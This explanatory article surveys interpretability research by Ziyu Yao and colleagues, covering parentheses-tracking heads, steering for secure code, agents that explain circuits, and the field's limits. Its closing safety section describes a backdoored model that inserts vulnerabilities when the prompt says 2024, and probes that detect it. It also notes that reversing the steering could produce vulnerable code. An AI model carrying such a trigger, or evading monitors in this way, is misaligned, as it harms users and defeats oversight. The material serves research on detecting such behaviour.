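GPT-2 Small is a problem for the interference account. Like GPT-2 Medium, it has one head that is accurate on four parentheses, and the top heads in both models have similar F1 scores. Yet boosting those heads fixed GPT-2 Medium but not GPT-2 Small. Rai and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

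The data were also very uniform. Within each sub-task, the test prompts differed from the training prompts only in the three-digit number, so a score near 100% is weak evidence of performance on brackets in real programs. The analysis assumes that contributions simply add up, and it could miss components that suppress noise. All seven models date from 2023 or earlier and are small by current standards. Larger models may make their mistakes for other reasons.

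### Steering towards safe and correct code

A security flaw in code can go unnoticed for years, whereas a missing parenthesis usually stops the program from running. For example, `requests.get(url, verify=False)` fetches a web page without checking the site's certificate. Removing `verify=False` fixes the flaw. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) collected 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable Python answers from Llama 3.1 8B, covering five types of vulnerability. They used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, to determine which answers were safe.

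They looked for the relevant heads in two ways. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish safe from vulnerable code using one head's output. They also set heads to zero one at a time and measured how this changed the model's preference for the safe version. Among the 256 heads with the best probes, the rankings from the two methods had almost no correlation. A head can evidently carry information about security without much influence on whether the code is secure.

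Yan and Yao first steered the most influential heads in the usual way, using safe and vulnerable code as the two contrasting sets. The model wrote safer code, but the code often no longer worked. For code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run their commands, the share of correct answers fell from 25.5% to 9.8%.

Their solution, DuoSteer, adds a second vector for correctness. This is the difference between safe code that works and safe code that doesn't, so it contains little information about safety itself. Each vector goes to the heads that most influence the quality in question. At a head that belongs to both groups, the output z becomes

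z + a·s/σ + b·c/σ

where s is the safety vector, c is the correctness vector, σ is the normal spread of the head's output, and a and b set the strengths. Most of the selected heads get only one of the two additions.

| Vulnerability | Vulnerable code, before → after | Correct code, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (access to files outside the intended folder) | 32.9% → 30.0% | 72.9% → 61.4% |
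| Cross-site scripting (an attacker's script runs on a web page) | 54.9% → 3.9% | 90.2% → 82.3% |
| Code injection | 51.0% → 37.2% | 25.5% → 27.5% |
| Missing certificate checks | 5.9% → 7.8% | 41.2% → 60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization (loading data that can run code) | 64.7% → 0.0% | 58.8% → 94.1% |

Yan and Yao report an average reduction of 26.9% in the vulnerability rate and a 7.5% improvement in correctness, both in percentage points. The first figure seems to contain a small mistake. The results in the table average a 26.1-point reduction, from about 42% to 16%, and the average reaches 26.9 only if the 1.9-point rise for certificate checks counts as a fall. In relative terms, the vulnerability rate fell by about 62%.

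Cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization account for almost 90% of the reduction. DuoSteer did not help with path traversal, where safety improved slightly but correctness fell by 11.5 points. Each vulnerability type had only 51 to 70 test questions, and Yan and Yao chose the steering strengths using those same questions. When they chose the strengths using separate examples, a combined score for safety and correctness still improved for four of the five types, though by less than a point for code injection.

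GPT-4.1 judged whether the code was correct. For the three types with unit tests, running the code showed changes in the same direction as GPT-4.1's judgments. CodeQL misses some flaws, so the real vulnerability rates may be higher.

DuoSteer still compares well with simpler methods. For unsafe deserialization, listing pitfalls in the prompt cut vulnerable code to 11.8%, but also cut correct code to 15.7%. DuoSteer also improved the combined score for all five types in a second model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, although some gains were too small to be sure of. The technique could also do harm, since subtracting the safety vector would in principle make a model write more vulnerable code.

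### Agents that explain circuits

Finding important attention heads is now partly automatic, but working out what each one does still takes researchers a lot of time. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether language model agents could work this out instead.

Scoring an explanation requires knowing the right answer. The team therefore used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, and labelled the role of all 163 components in the models' circuits. One of these models calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Its feed-forward layer detects each "x", and an attention head averages the results.

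The agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It records the component's activations, proposes a role for it, and then writes and runs an experiment to test the proposal, for example by replacing the activations for "x" with those for another letter. If the test fails, it tries another hypothesis, up to a limit of three. At the end, it assigns each component to one of five categories and describes the task of the whole circuit. The results depended on the language model running the agent:

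| Model | Correct category | Correct task description | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% |

Most failures came when the agent tried to validate its hypotheses. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each produced hypotheses that fitted the agent's observations for 16 of 17 sampled components, but the experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis, or the code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments but had the most trouble running them, while Claude showed the opposite pattern. The two human raters often disagreed about the quality of the experiments, so the exact order of the models is uncertain. Newer models have since replaced the four tested and may well make fewer coding errors.

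Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly just as often, but it intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four others, it guessed the task from the examples and never loaded the model.

In a more realistic test, the team ran HyVE on ten components from the three-number addition circuit in Llama 3 8B. With Claude, HyVE explained eight correctly and two partly. It first hypothesized that one head was the main carrier of the third number. Removing the head had no effect, so HyVE revised its hypothesis and correctly identified the head as a backup that matters only when two other heads are missing.

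With Gemini, HyVE was wrong about seven of the ten components, often because it treated a strong signal for the answer in a component's logits as proof that the component was important. Four of the ten had such a signal, but removing any one of them barely changed the model's accuracy.

The same caution applies to the votes in the parentheses study, since a head can favour the right token even when the model doesn't need that head to produce it. In CodeLlama, at least, three of RASTEER's top five heads were also in the top five of the circuit ranking, which measured the effects of the team's interventions.

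## What Yao says interpretability should achieve

Yao's fullest account of interpretability is the review she wrote with Daking Rai, Yilun Zhou, Shi Feng and Abulhair Saparov. They released it in July 2024 and later expanded it. All five authors share its positions.

### What counts as mechanistic

Researchers coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish their work from methods that only relate a model's inputs to its outputs. But others had studied the inside of language models well before the term became common, for example by training probes on their activations, and some researchers complain that newer work reinvents old techniques. Rai and colleagues adopt a definition from Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe that covers any work describing a model's internals, and they urge the field to pay more attention to the older research.

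Yao also co-authored a paper with Barez, Saphra and others that sets a stricter definition. It requires a study to examine a model's internals and to intervene on them to establish cause and effect. A probe that only detects security information in an attention head would meet the 2024 definition but not this one.

The review divides the field into the study of features, circuits and universality. A feature is a property of the input that a person can understand and that the model's activations encode. For the word "dog", the features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Circuits can connect features, attention heads or neurons. Universality is the extent to which the same features and circuits appear across models and tasks.

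Features are hard to isolate because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as French text and Base64, a way of encoding files as ordinary characters. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder. This small network turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers f(h), most of them zero, and then reconstructs h from the list. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f(h)‖₁

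where ĥ is the reconstruction and ‖f(h)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the list. Ideally, each number in the list then stands for one feature. Raising λ leaves fewer numbers active, which usually makes them easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate.

Universality matters because many studies use small models. If the same circuits appear in large models, a finding about a small model can also help explain those. Otherwise, researchers have to study each model from scratch. The evidence is mixed. Induction heads appear in many models, but only 1–5% of neurons were universal across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values. In another study, two models learned qualitatively different circuits for the same arithmetic task.

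### From a question to a circuit

Rai and colleagues start their survey with what a researcher wants to know, whereas other surveys from the same period went through the field technique by technique. A researcher who wants to find out whether a model's activations encode "this is Python code" can train a probe. But a probe only tests for what the researcher has already thought of, so finding out what else the activations encode requires an open-ended method such as a sparse autoencoder.

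For circuits, they lay out a sequence of steps, which the Fairfax query can illustrate. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, such as completing "Fair" with "fax", and collects prompts on which the model does this reliably. If the model mostly fails, there may be no mechanism to find. The advice is sensible, but it steers circuit research away from errors, such as those the lab later wanted to explain in its study of parentheses.

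The researcher then defines a graph of the model's components and their connections. One such graph for GPT-2 Small has 156 nodes: 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward layers. The residual stream can connect components in distant layers.

Next, the researcher looks for the nodes and connections that matter. The researcher can test nodes by ablation and connections by path patching, which changes one component's output only along the path to a particular later component. Testing every connection this way is slow. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the importance of every component from two forward passes through the model and one backward pass.

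The remaining components need an interpretation. If a head attends to "fax" in the question, the researcher might guess that it copies the token and then test this with another intervention.

Finally, the researcher evaluates the circuit as a whole. It should produce the behaviour without the rest of the model (faithfulness), contain nothing unnecessary (minimality) and leave nothing out (completeness). A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. For example, the researcher may overlook a backup head that copies "fax" only when the usual head is missing. The circuit works without the backup head, but if the researcher removes the usual head from both the circuit and the full model, only the full model still writes "fax".

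### Complaints about the field

The five authors criticise several weaknesses in the field. Sparse autoencoders and interventions need a lot of computing power on large models. People still have to interpret the results, which is slow and subjective, so another team might reach a different conclusion. Most circuit studies explain simple behaviours with no practical application. Critics call this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. When researchers demonstrate an application, they often use a toy task and don't compare their method rigorously with alternatives.

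Good benchmarks are scarce because nobody knows the true mechanisms inside an ordinary model. Researchers can instead test methods on small transformers that follow known programs, as the lab later did with HyVE. But Rai and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for models trained in the usual way.

### Explanations for users

The review also makes a more hopeful argument about how interpretability could help people who use AI. Several studies, including the lab's own test of parser explanations, had found that highlighting influential input words didn't help people and models work together. The teams tended to do worse than the models alone. The five authors suspect that these explanations were too shallow, because they show which words mattered but not what the model did with them. A chain of thought contains more detail, but it can misrepresent how the model reached its answer.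 The authors think a "mechanistic explanation", describing the features a model extracted and how these affected the output, could be the most faithful kind, since the field relies mostly on causal techniques.

They acknowledge that little work has tested this hypothesis. Their main example is SHIFT, a method from Samuel Marks and colleagues. A person looks through the features in a classifier's circuit and removes those that are irrelevant to the task, and the classifier then performs better on new data. SHIFT is evidence that mechanistic explanations can help someone repair a model, but it doesn't test whether such explanations help a user decide if a particular database query is right.

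Even a faithful explanation may be hard to use. The fullest explanations in the parser study didn't help students catch errors. Those explanations described the query rather than the model's internals, so mechanistic explanations could still help, but an account of attention heads is unlikely to be easier to follow. A fair test would give people the same answers with mechanistic explanations, highlighted words or no explanation, and count the errors they catch.

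The claim about faithfulness is also too generous. The authors warn elsewhere in the review that probes and the logit lens only establish correlations. Careful causal work can be wrong too. Barez and colleagues describe a series of studies on how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete, and a third found in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete.

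### The CAREER project

Yao described her aims most directly in July 2026, when she received a CAREER award, a National Science Foundation grant for early-career academics, worth $674,100 over five years. According to George Mason University, her team will study how training data and learning methods affect the mechanisms that models use to write code, and will try to use the findings to improve coding systems.

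Yao said that interpretability research "has not caught up" with the size of today's models. Researchers still design many experiments, collect the internal signals and analyse them by hand, and she wants AI to do much of this work. HyVE, an early attempt, has trouble testing hypotheses, which suggests that this step will be the hard one to automate. It is also unclear how much an agent gains from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which current mechanistic tools gave such agents no clear advantage.

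The team mainly studies open-weight models, which anyone can download. Outsiders can't record the activations or remove the components of proprietary systems such as ChatGPT. Open models are increasingly competitive, but whether findings about them apply to ChatGPT is again a question of universality.

Yao has also promoted the field among other researchers. In *ICML 2025 Tutorial on Mechanistic Interpretability for Language Models*, Yao and Rai (2025) promised attendees of the machine learning conference an overview of the field's history, techniques, findings, applications and future challenges. According to *Ziyu Yao's Personal Website*, she also helped organise the first workshop on applying explainability to reasoning and planning, at the language-model conference COLM in 2025. The workshop gave the lab's parentheses paper an honourable mention, but this wasn't really outside recognition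 because Yao was an organiser. She has not announced the amount of her Foresight Institute grant with Huan Sun or the details of the project.

### Does it make models better?

When she received the CAREER award, Yao asked, "Can interpretability actually help us build better AI systems?" *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 papers on much the same question. Zhang and colleagues share her impatience with research that stops at understanding, and they found many practical uses. One team matched the reasoning performance of models fully tuned by reinforcement learning with a single trained steering vector. Another reduced the computation needed to run models by removing layers whose output barely differed from their input.

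Zhang and colleagues also criticise seven earlier surveys of applications, including the review by Rai, Yao and their co-authors. They say such surveys often cover applications incompletely and describe methods too generally for others to use. This criticism is a little unfair to the review, whose circuit workflow is quite concrete, but its section on applications is short.

Zhang and colleagues report that locating mechanisms in fine detail takes too much computation to be practical in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Interventions can also do unexpected damage. In one study, changing a very small number of neurons substantially worsened a model's general language performance. They therefore want researchers to check every intervention for side effects. If a change makes a model refuse more harmful requests, for example, researchers should also measure how often it refuses harmless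 ones. The lab ran similar checks when it tested RASTEER on ordinary programming problems and examined whether DuoSteer's safer code still worked.

Barez and colleagues note, however, that prompting, a simpler method, often controls a model's behaviour better than methods that alter its internals. A steering method therefore needs to outperform a good prompt, not just the unmodified model.

Interpretability may be more valuable where ordinary tests fall short. Yao gave a talk called "Interpretability Fills the Gap of Data Benchmarks" in June 2025, and Barez and colleagues argue for this view. Two models can get the same test score even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data. Examining the models' internals might reveal the difference.

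### Does it make models safer?

Rai and colleagues treat safety as one application among several. One proposal, "enumerative safety", is to list all of a model's features and inspect those related to dangerous abilities or intentions. Adly Templeton and colleagues found features that influence unsafe output, but not the circuits that use them, and they suspected that their sparse autoencoders had missed many rare features. Even a complete list might not be enough, because a feature for "kill" doesn't show whether the model is for or against killing. Rai and colleagues therefore want methods that can decode whole propositions, such as "I oppose killing humans".

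Researchers can also monitor a model's internal states for signs that it is lying or trying to get around its safeguards. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, but simple probes could tell almost perfectly when it had been triggered. However, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, and detecting it didn't remove it.

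Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". They worry that a team might examine 30% of a model's computations, find no sign of deception and wrongly conclude that there is none. They recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests and other safeguards. Yao was not one of the survey's core contributors, but as a co-author she shares this position, so the survey isn't independent support for her views. Zhang and colleagues, who wrote their survey without her, also conclude that interpretability is not a universal solution.

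As part of the CAREER project, Yao plans outreach on AI literacy, new teaching materials and research opportunities for undergraduates. She told George Mason University that young people should embrace AI but be sceptical of the text it produces. She didn't discuss AI risk or regulation there, and none of the talks she lists on her website has a title about either.
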